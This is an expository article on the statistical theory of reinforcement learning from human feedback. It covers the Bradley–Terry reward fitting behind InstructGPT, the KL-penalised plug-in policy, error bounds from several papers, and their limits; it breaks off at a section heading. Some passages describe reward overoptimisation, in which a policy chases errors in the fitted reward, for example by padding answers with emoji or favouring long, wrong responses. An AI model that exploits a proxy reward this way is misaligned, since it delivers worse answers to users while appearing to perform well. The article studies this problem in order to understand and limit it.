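# When a fitted reward can stand in for the true reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback

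## How a fitted reward replaces the true one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems toward goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions, to increase a numerical reward. The reward is easy to state in chess, but nobody can write a function that scores answers to arbitrary questions. Developers instead ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward function to those choices, and train the policy on the fitted function. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all used this method.

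Theorists assume that people's preferences come from a true reward, written r*, which nobody observes. Training instead raises a proxy reward, r̂, which is fitted to comparisons people made between answers. The two functions can match closely on those answers and still differ greatly on the answers the trained system ends up giving. Whether a high proxy reward means a high true reward therefore depends on more than the size of the dataset.

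### From comparisons to a policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which set the pattern for replacing the true reward with a fitted one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers and started with GPT-3, a language model trained only to continue internet text. The labelers first wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, for about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. Finally, OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to adjust the fine-tuned language model to earn higher scores from the reward model on 31,000 other prompts. These prompts had no human labels, so the reward model's scores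 were the only measure of response quality in this step.

Theorists usually simplify this to a contextual bandit, in which a prompt s is drawn from a distribution ρ, the policy picks a response a and receives a reward, and the episode ends. The simplification loses little here because OpenAI's training environment had the same form.

### The linear reward and its likelihood

Most of the proofs start from a further simplification. A feature map φ turns a prompt and response into a vector of d numbers, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them:

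r*(s,a) = ⟨θ*, φ(s,a)⟩

Learning the reward then means estimating the d weights in θ*. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) apply this to language models by taking φ to be the pretrained network with its last layer removed. This makes d large. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give it as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

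Engineers build reward models in much this way. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the reward model began as a random linear function of the network's final embedding, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a scalar output on top of a transformer, usually read at the last token. But the proofs generally hold φ fixed and fit only θ, whereas engineers let the whole network change during fitting. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this difference in a footnote about InstructGPT and fix φ to simplify the analysis. A theorem about fixed features therefore covers only the last layer of a real reward model.

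Something has to connect rewards to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that response a₁ beats response a₀ a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(a₁ beats a₀ | s) = σ(r*(s,a₁) − r*(s,a₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and when the gap is large, the one with the higher reward is almost certain to be preferred. Economists call this formula the binary logit model of discrete choice.

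Suppose φ has two entries, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 and length in hundreds of words, and the true weights are θ* = (2, 0.5). Response A is accurate and short, with features (0.9, 0.4). Response B is less accurate and longer, with features (0.3, 0.8). Their true rewards are 2.0 and 1.0, so the gap is 1 and a labeler prefers A with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. About one labeler in four will pick B, and under the model, these choices are noise rather than differences of opinion. Real labelers are about this noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. If every pair had the same gap and labelers chose independently, each would pick the better response with probability of about 0.84, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.6.

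Given n comparisons, let xᵢ be the features of the winner minus the features of the loser in comparison i. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the weight vector under which the observed choices were most probable:

θ̂ = argmax over θ of Σᵢ log σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩), subject to ‖θ‖ ≤ B

This is logistic regression on feature differences. When A wins a single comparison, the weights (2, 0.5) contribute log 0.73 ≈ −0.31 to the sum; if B had won, they would contribute −1.31. If some weight vector ranks every pair in the dataset correctly, as happens with a single comparison, scaling up that vector keeps increasing the likelihood, so no maximum exists without the limit B on the length of θ. The fitted weights θ̂ give the proxy reward r̂(s,a) = ⟨θ̂, φ(s,a)⟩.

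### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons cannot determine r* completely, no matter how many are collected. Adding any function c(s) of the prompt alone to r*(s,a) leaves the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt unchanged, so every choice probability stays the same too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". OpenAI used this freedom to shift InstructGPT's reward so that the labelers' own sample answers scored zero on average.

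Labelers' errors make it possible to infer the scale of the reward. If labelers never erred, their choices would show that A is better than B but not by how much. Under the logistic formula, the difference in reward can be calculated from how often they choose the worse response. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisy comparisons of this kind determine strictly more about the reward than error-free ones. They also warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. If labelers were twice as erratic as the model assumes, the fitted reward would have half the scale of the true one.

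Skalse and colleagues consider such ambiguity harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt is harmless, even if the constant differs between prompts, because it cannot change which response to a prompt is best. In tasks with many steps, comparisons of whole episodes leave room for extra rewards that add up to the same constant along every path, and these are harmless too.

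Comparisons don't determine the reward's weights along directions in feature space that they don't cover. Suppose labelers compare A with B thousands of times and A wins 73 percent of the comparisons. Their features differ by (0.6, −0.4), so fitting the data requires only that 0.6θ₁ − 0.4θ₂ = 1. The true weights (2, 0.5) satisfy this equation, but so do (4, 3.5), which put seven times as much weight on length and have the same likelihood. Zhu and colleagues allow for such ties by letting θ̂ be any weights that maximise the likelihood. Now suppose there is a third response, C, which no labeler has seen. It is long and mostly wrong, with features (0.1, 1.8).

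| Response | Accuracy | Length | True reward, weights (2, 0.5) | Proxy reward, weights (4, 3.5) | Proxy reward minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 3.7 |

After the harmless shift in the last column, the proxy is exactly right about A and B but ranks C first by a wide margin. More comparisons of A with B would not help. Zhu and colleagues note that when every response has its own weight, the comparisons must form a connected graph, with a chain of compared pairs linking any two responses. Requiring the weights to sum to zero then fixes the constant that comparisons cannot determine. When responses share features, the feature differences between compared responses must span every direction in which the responses under consideration can differ.

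### The plug-in policy

A plug-in policy takes the proxy reward at face value and maximises it. In the greedy form it simply picks the top-scoring response:

π̂(s) = argmax over a of r̂(s,a)

Language-model developers do something milder. They start from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model after it has learned to imitate the sample answers, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) over responses drawn from the new policy. The objective for each prompt is

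E_{a∼π}[r̂(s,a)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where a large η means a light charge. (Many papers write β or τ for 1/η.) *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives one of the reasons for the charge: it keeps the policy from producing outputs too unlike those on which the reward model was trained.

The best policy for this objective has a closed form:

π̂(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(η r̂(s,a)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = E_{a∼π_ref}[exp(η r̂(s,a))]

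The proof takes one substitution. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r̂ = (1/η)·[log(π̂/π_ref) + log Z]. Put that into the objective and, for any policy π, it becomes

(1/η) · log Z(s) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π̂)

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies coincide. So π̂ is the unique maximiser, and the objective for any other policy π is lower by exactly KL(π ‖ π̂)/η. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) states this identity as a lemma. Shifting the reward by c(s) multiplies the numerator and Z(s) by the same factor, which cancels, so this ambiguity does not change the penalised policy either.

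The formula multiplies the reference probability of each response by an exponential in its proxy reward. If the reference policy produces A and B with probability 0.495 each and C with probability 0.01, the plug-in policy produces C about 7 percent of the time at η = 1 and 76 percent of the time at η = 3. As η grows, the plug-in policy approaches the greedy policy restricted to responses that the reference policy can produce.

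Z(s) is intractable for a language model because it averages over every possible response, and PPO only approximates the optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) avoids both computing Z(s) and running PPO. It solves the closed form for the reward, which gives a log-ratio of policies plus a term in Z(s). That term cancels in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt, so one can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. This removes the separate reward model, but the policy's own probabilities still implicitly define a fitted reward.

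Theorists were slow to include the KL penalty. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier proofs for departing from practice by analysing the greedy policy. Results proved without the penalty do not automatically hold with it, or vice versa, partly because the two settings use different standards of success.

### Where the loss comes from

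The value of a policy is its average true reward, J(π) = E[r*(s,a)], with prompts drawn from ρ and responses from π. Its suboptimality is the shortfall from the best policy π*:

SubOpt(π̂) = J(π*) − J(π̂)

In the example with A, B and C, the greedy plug-in policy chooses C and loses 2.0 − 1.1 = 0.9. When the objective includes the KL penalty, Zhao and colleagues subtract the penalty from both values and define π* as the policy proportional to π_ref · exp(η r*), which the same training would produce with the true reward.

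Write Ĵ(π) for the value that the proxy reward assigns to a policy. Adding and subtracting two terms splits the loss into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ is by construction the policy with the highest proxy value. Hence

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The loss is at most the amount by which the proxy underestimates the best policy plus the amount by which it overestimates the learned policy. The bound also holds for the penalised objective, because J and Ĵ include the same KL penalty, which cancels when they are subtracted for the same policy. Zhu and colleagues use the same decomposition to analyse a more cautious policy than the plug-in policy.

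Comparisons don't determine the level of the reward, so "underestimate" and "overestimate" make sense only relative to a common zero point. Adding a constant to r̂ changes the two brackets by opposite amounts, so their sum stays the same. With linear rewards, the sum equals the inner product of θ* − θ̂ with the difference between the average features of π* and those of π̂, so it depends only on the weight error along that direction. In the table, once the proxy is shifted to match the true reward for A, the underestimate of the best policy is 0 and the overestimate of the learned policy is 2.6. The bound of 2.6 exceeds the actual loss of 0.9 by 1.7, which is how much higher the proxy scores C than A.

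The overestimate is the more dangerous of the two. The best policy π* does not depend on the comparison data, so the proxy is as likely to underestimate its reward as to overestimate it. But training selects the learned policy for high proxy reward, and a policy can score highly because the proxy greatly overestimates its true reward. If a hundred responses have the same true reward, and each proxy score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one, the errors roughly cancel across the hundred, but the top-scoring response has an expected error of about 2.5. A language model chooses among far more than a hundred responses. Zhao and colleagues mention policies that fill their answers with bold type or emoji because the learned reward happens to give these high scores.

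The source of the data makes this worse, because most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between responses from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Labelers had therefore seen relatively few of the responses that training later favoured. OpenAI added its KL penalty specifically to counter overoptimization, the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

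### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether a fitted reward is good enough often conflate three questions that need different evidence. One is how far the fitted weights θ̂ are from the true weights θ*, given n comparisons of d-dimensional features. Statisticians can bound this distance, though in a norm that excludes error in directions without data.

Another question is whether an accurate fitted reward leads to a good policy. In the example above, the reward fit perfectly on everything compared, but the policy was still bad. The outcome depends on coverage, meaning how well the compared responses inform the directions that determine a policy's value, and on whether training allows for uncertainty. One way to allow for it is pessimism, which scores each policy by the lowest value that plausible weights give it. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is weaker evidence here than it looks.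 InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4 percent of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6 percent of the time. But these figures measure accuracy on pairs like the ones in the dataset, not on the responses that training on the reward will push a policy toward.

The model itself may also be wrong. The true reward may not be linear in the features, and choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry formula. People may disagree for reasons other than noise, in which case, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the fit acts as a hidden social welfare function, determining whose preferences count by a rule nobody chose. Even an accurate model of preferences can differ from the true reward, because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer. In InstructGPT the gap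 was partly deliberate. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, then told labelers in the final evaluation to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what it really cared about. More training comparisons would have brought θ̂ closer to the weights behind the labelers' training choices, which were not quite the weights OpenAI wanted.

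## Proofs that the fitted weights approach the true weights

Zhu and colleagues prove that, as comparisons accumulate, the fitted weights approach the true weights in every direction the comparisons cover. For d weights and n comparisons, the error shrinks like √(d/n), as in ordinary regression. But the constant multiplying this rate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and later work has tried to reduce it.

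### Measuring the error

Ordinary distance between θ̂ and θ* is a poor measure of error here. Comparisons of A with B fit the weights (4, 3.5) exactly as well as the true weights (2, 0.5), so no theorem can promise that θ̂ ends up near θ* in every direction. The proofs instead weight each direction by how much the data inform it. The data covariance records this:

Σ = (1/n) · (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)

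where xᵢ is again the difference in features between the two responses in comparison i. The weighted norm of a vector v is ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv). Write Δ = θ̂ − θ* for the weight error. Multiplying out gives

‖Δ‖²_Σ = the average over i of ⟨Δ, xᵢ⟩²

The proxy's error about the reward gap in comparison i is ⟨Δ, xᵢ⟩, so ‖Δ‖_Σ is the root mean square of these errors over the compared pairs. In the example, Δ = (2, 3) has an ordinary length of 3.6, but its inner product with the feature difference (0.6, −0.4) is zero, so its weighted norm is also zero.

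The proof uses the inverse of Σ, which does not exist when some direction lacks data. Adding λI to Σ, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number, makes it invertible and changes the squared norm to ‖Δ‖²_Σ + λ‖Δ‖².

### The bound

Suppose that no feature vector is longer than L, that the true weights are no longer than B, and that labelers choose independently according to the Bradley–Terry model. The lemma treats the compared pairs as fixed, so all the randomness is in the labels. Then for any λ > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

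‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² )

C is a number that does not depend on the problem, and

γ = 1/(2 + e^(−2LB) + e^(2LB))

is the smallest slope that the logistic function can have at any reward gap the assumptions allow. Zhu and colleagues print LB in the lemma where their proof derives 2LB. The proof is right, because the difference of two vectors of length L can have length 2L. It matters: at LB = 5 the printed version makes γ about 146 times too large.

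All weight vectors within this distance of θ̂ form a confidence set, which contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ. The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions with plenty of data and wide in the others.

### The proof

The proof uses the shape of the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood per comparison. The loss curves upward around the true weights θ*, so distant weights have a clearly higher loss than θ* unless the loss at θ* slopes down steeply enough toward them. That slope is an average of labeling noise, so it is small. The fitted weights θ̂ have a loss no higher than that of θ*, so θ̂ must be close to θ*.

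To keep the noise separate from the choice of pairs, fix an order within each pair before anyone labels it. Let zᵢ be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let yᵢ be 1 if the labeler picks the first response and 0 otherwise. Since zᵢ is either xᵢ or −xᵢ, the data covariance stays the same. The loss is

ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(⟨θ, zᵢ⟩) + (1 − yᵢ) log σ(−⟨θ, zᵢ⟩) ]

(Σᵢ denotes a sum over comparisons, and Σ alone the data covariance.) Differentiating twice eliminates the labels and leaves the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

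∇²ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ σ′(⟨θ, zᵢ⟩) zᵢzᵢᵀ, where σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) = 1/(2 + e^(−u) + e^u)

This is the data covariance again, except that each comparison now counts in proportion to the slope of the logistic function at its reward gap. The slope is 1/4 at a gap of zero and falls toward zero as the gap grows. Because ‖θ‖ ≤ B and ‖zᵢ‖ ≤ 2L, no gap exceeds 2LB, and so no slope is below γ. The loss therefore curves at least γ times as strongly as the data covariance in every direction, and a Taylor expansion around θ* gives

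ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ*) − ⟨∇ℓ(θ*), Δ⟩ ≥ (γ/2) ‖Δ‖²_Σ

Zhu and colleagues leave out the ½, which affects only C.

Next comes the optimality of θ̂. It minimises the loss over all weights no longer than B, and θ* is one of the candidates, so ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ*). Dropping that difference from the left side leaves

(γ/2) ‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −⟨∇ℓ(θ*), Δ⟩ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹} · ‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI}

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the optimiser stops early, at a loss within ε of the minimum, the right side grows by only ε.

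What remains is the gradient at the true weights:

∇ℓ(θ*) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Vᵢzᵢ, where Vᵢ = yᵢ − σ(⟨θ*, zᵢ⟩)

Vᵢ is the label (1 if A wins, 0 if B wins) minus the probability that A wins. If A beats B with probability 0.73, Vᵢ is 0.27 when A wins and −0.73 when A loses, which averages to zero. The proof uses the Bradley–Terry model only to get this zero average. If real choices follow some other formula, the Vᵢ may have a nonzero average, which collecting more labels won't remove. The proof also needs the Vᵢ to be independent, which is questionable when about 40 labelers, each with their own tastes, judge tens of thousands of prompts.

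Stack the Vᵢ into a vector V and the zᵢ into the rows of a matrix Z. The squared size of the gradient is then a quadratic form in the noise:

‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖²_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹} = VᵀMV, where M = (1/n²) Z(Σ+λI)⁻¹Zᵀ

V has n entries, but M has rank at most d, so most of the noise cancels. Let μ₁, …, μ_d be the eigenvalues of Σ. Since ZᵀZ = nΣ, the trace of M is (1/n) Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ+λ), which is at most d/n. Each Vᵢ has variance at most 1/4, so VᵀMV averages at most d/(4n), which is where the d/n comes from.

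An average is not enough for a confidence set, so Zhu and colleagues apply a tail bound that Hsu, Kakade and Zhang published in 2012 for quadratic forms in noise with light tails. It depends on M only through its trace, the trace of M² (at most d/n²) and its largest eigenvalue (at most 1/n). With t = log(1/δ), it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

VᵀMV ≤ (d + 2√(dt) + 2t)/(4n)

The 4 appears in the denominator because each Vᵢ lies in an interval of length 1. Zhu and colleagues use only |Vᵢ| ≤ 1, so they lose that factor, which again goes into C. Because the tail bound covers all directions at once, they avoid a union bound and get smaller logarithmic factors than earlier work on duelling bandits, the problem of learning which options are best from pairwise comparisons.

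If every direction has data, λ can be zero, and combining the last few displays gives a bound with no unspecified constant:

‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ (1/γ) · √( (d + 2√(dt) + 2t)/n )

Otherwise, write u for ‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI} and g for the size of the gradient. Both weight vectors have length at most B, so ‖Δ‖ ≤ 2B. Adding (γ/2)λ‖Δ‖² to both sides of the earlier inequality gives

(γ/2) u² ≤ g·u + 2γλB²

and solving it gives u² ≤ 4g²/γ² + 8λB². Inserting the bound on g² proves the lemma, and C = √8 is large enough.

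If λ were fixed, the bound would not shrink to zero as n grows. Zhu and colleagues recommend λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms under the root equal, so the λ term increases the bound by only a factor of √2.

### One weight per response

The lemma generalises a 2015 result by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, who gave every item its own weight instead of a feature vector. In that tabular case, Σ is the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph divided by n, so it depends only on how often labelers compared each pair. If the graph is connected and the weights sum to zero, the bound holds with λ = 0.

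Which pairs labelers compare still affects how tightly the result bounds ordinary squared distance. That bound is the bound on the squared weighted norm divided by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ. With ten responses, the eigenvalue is 2/9, or about 0.22, if labelers compare all 45 pairs equally often. If they compare only neighbours in a chain, it is about 0.011, and the guarantee on squared distance is 20 times weaker for the same number of labels. The chain gives a weaker guarantee because the gap between its two ends is the sum of nine estimated gaps, whose errors add up.

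Shah and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that no estimator can improve on the rate d/n for the squared error in general, and Zhu and colleagues note that a similar argument applies to their own lemma. The lower bound does not rule out a better dependence on γ.

### Why near-certain preferences are expensive

The bound contains 1/γ, which grows like e^(2LB). We can see the effect by calculating how many comparisons the constant-free bound requires to guarantee a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in the reward gap with 95 percent confidence when d = 4,096, the feature dimension of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

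| LB | Largest possible gap | γ | Comparisons required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.105 | 39 million |
| 2 | 4 | 0.018 | 1.4 billion |
| 3 | 6 | 0.0025 | 71 billion |
| 5 | 10 | 0.000045 | 210 trillion |

No preference dataset comes near these numbers. With 30,000 comparisons and LB = 1, the bound on the error is 3.6. The assumptions alone guarantee an error of at most 4, because the true gap and the fitted gap both lie between −2 and 2. So the lemma shows how the error shrinks, but it can't be used to certify a reward model of realistic size.

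Part of this pessimism comes from d. Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful prompts and responses to lie near a low-dimensional surface. The trace in the proof effectively counts only directions whose eigenvalues are large compared with λ. If the compared responses differed in 100 directions, the requirement at LB = 1 would fall from 39 million to about 1.3 million.

The rest comes from γ, which reflects a real difficulty in estimating large gaps. At a gap of 10, a labeler picks the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons. A few thousand labels would probably contain no such choice, and without one we cannot tell a gap of 10 from a gap of 12. Liu and colleagues express this using Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation can reveal about a parameter. A comparison contributes σ′(gap)·zzᵀ, so it is most informative when the two responses have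 very different features but nearly equal rewards. However, γ is a worst case over all allowed gaps, and the slope σ′ is 0.14 at a gap of 1.6, the value inferred earlier from how often InstructGPT's labelers agreed.

### A norm that follows the curvature

The proof above gives a looser bound than necessary for such comparisons. It uses the smallest possible curvature and the largest possible noise, but no single comparison has both. A near-certain comparison has little curvature and equally little noise, since the variance of Vᵢ is exactly σ′(⟨θ*, zᵢ⟩).

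A local norm takes advantage of this. Replace the data covariance with the Hessian at the true weights:

H = (1/n) Σᵢ σ′(⟨θ*, zᵢ⟩) zᵢzᵢᵀ

The covariance of the gradient is then exactly H/n. If H is invertible, the gradient's squared norm weighted by H⁻¹ averages d/n, which does not depend on γ. The curvature changes gradually between θ* and θ̂, because σ′ changes by at most a factor of e^h when the gap changes by h.

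Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, apply this idea to reward learning. They define κ as the largest value of 1/σ′ over all allowed gaps, so κ is at most 1/γ. Maximum likelihood then has an error of order κ√d, with no √n because they measure error through the sum of the zᵢzᵢᵀ rather than the average. Their own estimator has an error of order √d in a local norm, up to logarithms. Converting to the unweighted norm multiplies this by √κ, giving √(κd). This is smaller than the maximum likelihood error by a factor of √κ, which is about 3 at LB = 1 and about 148 at LB = 5. The number of comparisons required therefore grows with κ rather than κ², although their constants are larger than those behind the table.

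In related bandit problems, researchers have gone further and confined κ to terms that vanish quickly. Li and colleagues believe that this is impossible in RLHF because success there is measured by the reward itself, rather than by the probability of winning a comparison as in the bandit results. When a reward gap grows from 10 to 12, the reward changes by 2 but the probability hardly changes. They do not claim that this proves √κ is unavoidable.

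### When later comparisons depend on earlier answers

Developers often collect comparisons in rounds. They fit a reward, train a policy on it, and ask labelers to compare the new policy's responses. Li and colleagues cite the Claude and Llama 2 projects as evidence that this improves models. The proof above does not cover this procedure, because the pair zᵢ depends on the earlier labels. M therefore depends on V, and the tail bound for a quadratic form does not apply.

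Given everything that happened before comparison i, the noise Vᵢ still averages to zero. The running sum of the Vᵢzᵢ is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next step is always zero. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári used a tail bound for such sums in their 2011 work on linear bandits, and analyses of logistic bandits, where the feedback is a yes or no with logistic probability, build on the same idea. The bound requires λ > 0 and contains roughly d times the logarithm of the number of comparisons in place of d.

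In return, the confidence set is valid at every step simultaneously. This is useful even when nobody chooses pairs adaptively, because the fixed-sample bound's stated probability of error no longer holds if someone checks the bound after each batch and stops as soon as the confidence set looks small enough.

Li and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for an estimator that uses each comparison once and then discards it. After comparison t, it moves the weights against the gradient of that comparison's loss, with small steps in directions where curvature has already accumulated and larger ones elsewhere. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights then satisfy, for every t,

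‖θ* − θ̃ₜ‖_{Hₜ} ≤ a constant times √d · (log(t/δ))²

where θ̃ₜ is the current estimate and Hₜ is λI plus the curvature summed over the comparisons so far. The constant still depends on L and B, though not exponentially.

Each new estimate depends on the label it has just used, so the usual concentration arguments do not apply. Li and colleagues therefore introduce an intermediate prediction, averaged over a distribution of weights around the previous estimate. This prediction does not depend on the new label, so they can use concentration to compare it with the true weights and a stability argument to compare it with the new estimate.

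Maximum likelihood needs repeated passes over the data, so its running time grows like n log n, while a one-pass method takes time proportional to n. The experiments support the claim about running time better than the statistical claim. Li and colleagues fitted rewards to the UltraFeedback dataset, using 4,096 features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With 6,400 randomly chosen comparisons, the one-pass method took 1,456 seconds and maximum likelihood took 4,876. Their accuracies on held-out comparisons were 69.0 and 69.5 percent, a difference within the variation between runs. In another test, with up to 30,000 comparisons, the one-pass method learned faster, most clearly below 10,000. Neither test measures the weight error that the theorem bounds, because nobody knows θ* for a real dataset.

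### Rankings of more than two responses

InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time. The usual model for such rankings is Plackett–Luce, in which the labeler picks a favourite from all K responses with probability proportional to e^(reward), then a favourite from the rest, and so on. For K = 2 it reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Zhu and colleagues analyse two ways of fitting the weights. The full-likelihood estimator maximises the probability of the complete rankings. The pairwise method, which OpenAI used, splits each ranking of K responses into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and treats them as separate comparisons. It still targets the true weights, because under Plackett–Luce any two responses in a ranking follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

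Both estimators satisfy bounds like the one for pairs, with Σ averaging over all the pairs in each ranking. For the full likelihood, the bound has an extra factor of K⁴ under the root, which is 6,561 for K = 9. Zhu and colleagues attribute this factor to a loose analysis. They also treat K as a small constant, since people struggle to rank more than about seven items. The printed proof has a gap. It bounds the squared length of the whole noise vector by a multiple of d, although the vector has an entry for every pair in every ranking. Bounding the trace, as in the proof for pairs, fixes this.

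With many rankings, however, the full likelihood gives a more accurate estimate than splitting. Both estimators become normally distributed around θ*, but the full likelihood has the lower variance. Its variance is the inverse of the Fisher information, the lowest that a well-behaved estimator can reach in the limit. Splitting does not maximise the likelihood of the data, because it treats the pairs in a ranking as independent when they are not. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, but splitting counts that third result as new evidence.

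To see how much this matters, suppose that all K responses have the same true reward and that each has its own weight. The variance formulas then reduce to (K−1)/(K−1−1/2−…−1/K) for the full likelihood and 4(K+1)/(3K) for splitting, in every direction that changes reward differences. The table gives these variances per ranking, along with the variance one would calculate for splitting by wrongly assuming that the pairs are independent.

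| K | Full likelihood | Splitting into pairs | Splitting, if pairs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.57 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.30 | 1.48 | 0.44 |

In this case splitting increases the variance only slightly, by about 6 percent with four responses and 14 percent with nine. The bigger risk is overcounting the evidence. For the splitting estimator, the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine provide only about as much information as 11 independent pairs, so a confidence set computed with n equal to the number of pairs will be far too small.

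### A bound from the fitted weights

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to make the bound computable. They object that existing bounds depend on unknown quantities, such as the true weights, or on terms that remain even with infinite data. For linear rewards they prove, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ (1/ζ) · ((λ+α)/α) · √( (d + 2√(d·log(2/δ)) + 2·log(2/δ))/n )

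Here α is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, and ζ, which plays the role of γ, is the smallest logistic slope over the pairs in the dataset and all allowed weights.

For linear rewards, the bound of Chen and colleagues gives explicit constants, which the bound of Zhu and colleagues does not, but its rate is no faster. Chen and colleagues call their bound tighter because it has no λB² term and so goes to zero for any λ. This overstates the difference, because their bound requires α > 0, meaning that every direction has data, and in that case the older lemma also holds with λ = 0.

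Their assumptions are looser in that a label may be any number between 0 and 1, as long as its average follows the logistic formula, so labelers can express a mild preference. In other respects they are stricter. Zhu and colleagues' lemma holds even when some directions have no data, whereas the new bound gives no information if α = 0. Both papers limit the length of the weights to B, so even then the error can't exceed 2B, and the older lemma still bounds it in the directions that do have data. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' argument that "any discussion of error bounds becomes meaningless" in this case because the error can be arbitrarily large in some subspace. The case is common. With 4,096 features, α is zero whenever there are fewer than 4,096 comparisons, and close to zero whenever the features lie near a low-dimensional surface.

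Their second theorem replaces the true weights in the formula with the fitted ones. This helps for non-linear rewards, where the covariance Σ depends on the weights. For linear rewards, Σ depends only on the features, so the first theorem already avoids the true weights. With 4,096 features, 95 percent confidence and λ = 0, the second theorem's bound for linear rewards is at least 300 times looser than the first's. Both bounds also depend, through ζ, on B, which limits the length of the true weights. Nobody observes those weights, so anyone computing either bound has to assume a value for B.

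### Directions without data

The lemma also limits the error for a pair that no labeler has seen. If z is the difference in features between the two responses, then

|⟨Δ, z⟩| ≤ ‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI} · ‖z‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}

The first factor shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The second depends on how well the data cover z.

In the dataset that contains only comparisons of A with B, the second factor for that pair is just under 1, so the error in the gap shrinks like 1/√n. The features of C minus those of A are (−0.8, 1.4), which lies partly in a direction without data, and the second factor for this pair is about √(4 + 0.52/λ). Zhu and colleagues' recommended λ shrinks like 1/n, so the second factor grows like √n and cancels the decrease in the first. The bound on the error therefore levels off at about C·B, where C here is the constant from the lemma. The proof gives C = √8, so the bound is about 2.8B, which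 is weaker than what ‖Δ‖ ≤ 2B already implies for the part of the gap without data.

Directions with very little data are nearly as bad. In a four-action counterexample by Zhu and colleagues, the dataset has only one comparison in a direction that matters, and the plug-in policy keeps failing no matter how large n becomes.

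## Proofs that carry the weight error over to the policy

The coverage needed to learn a good policy depends on how training uses the fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that a pessimistic policy can succeed where the plug-in policy, trained on the same comparisons, keeps failing.

### The coverage factor

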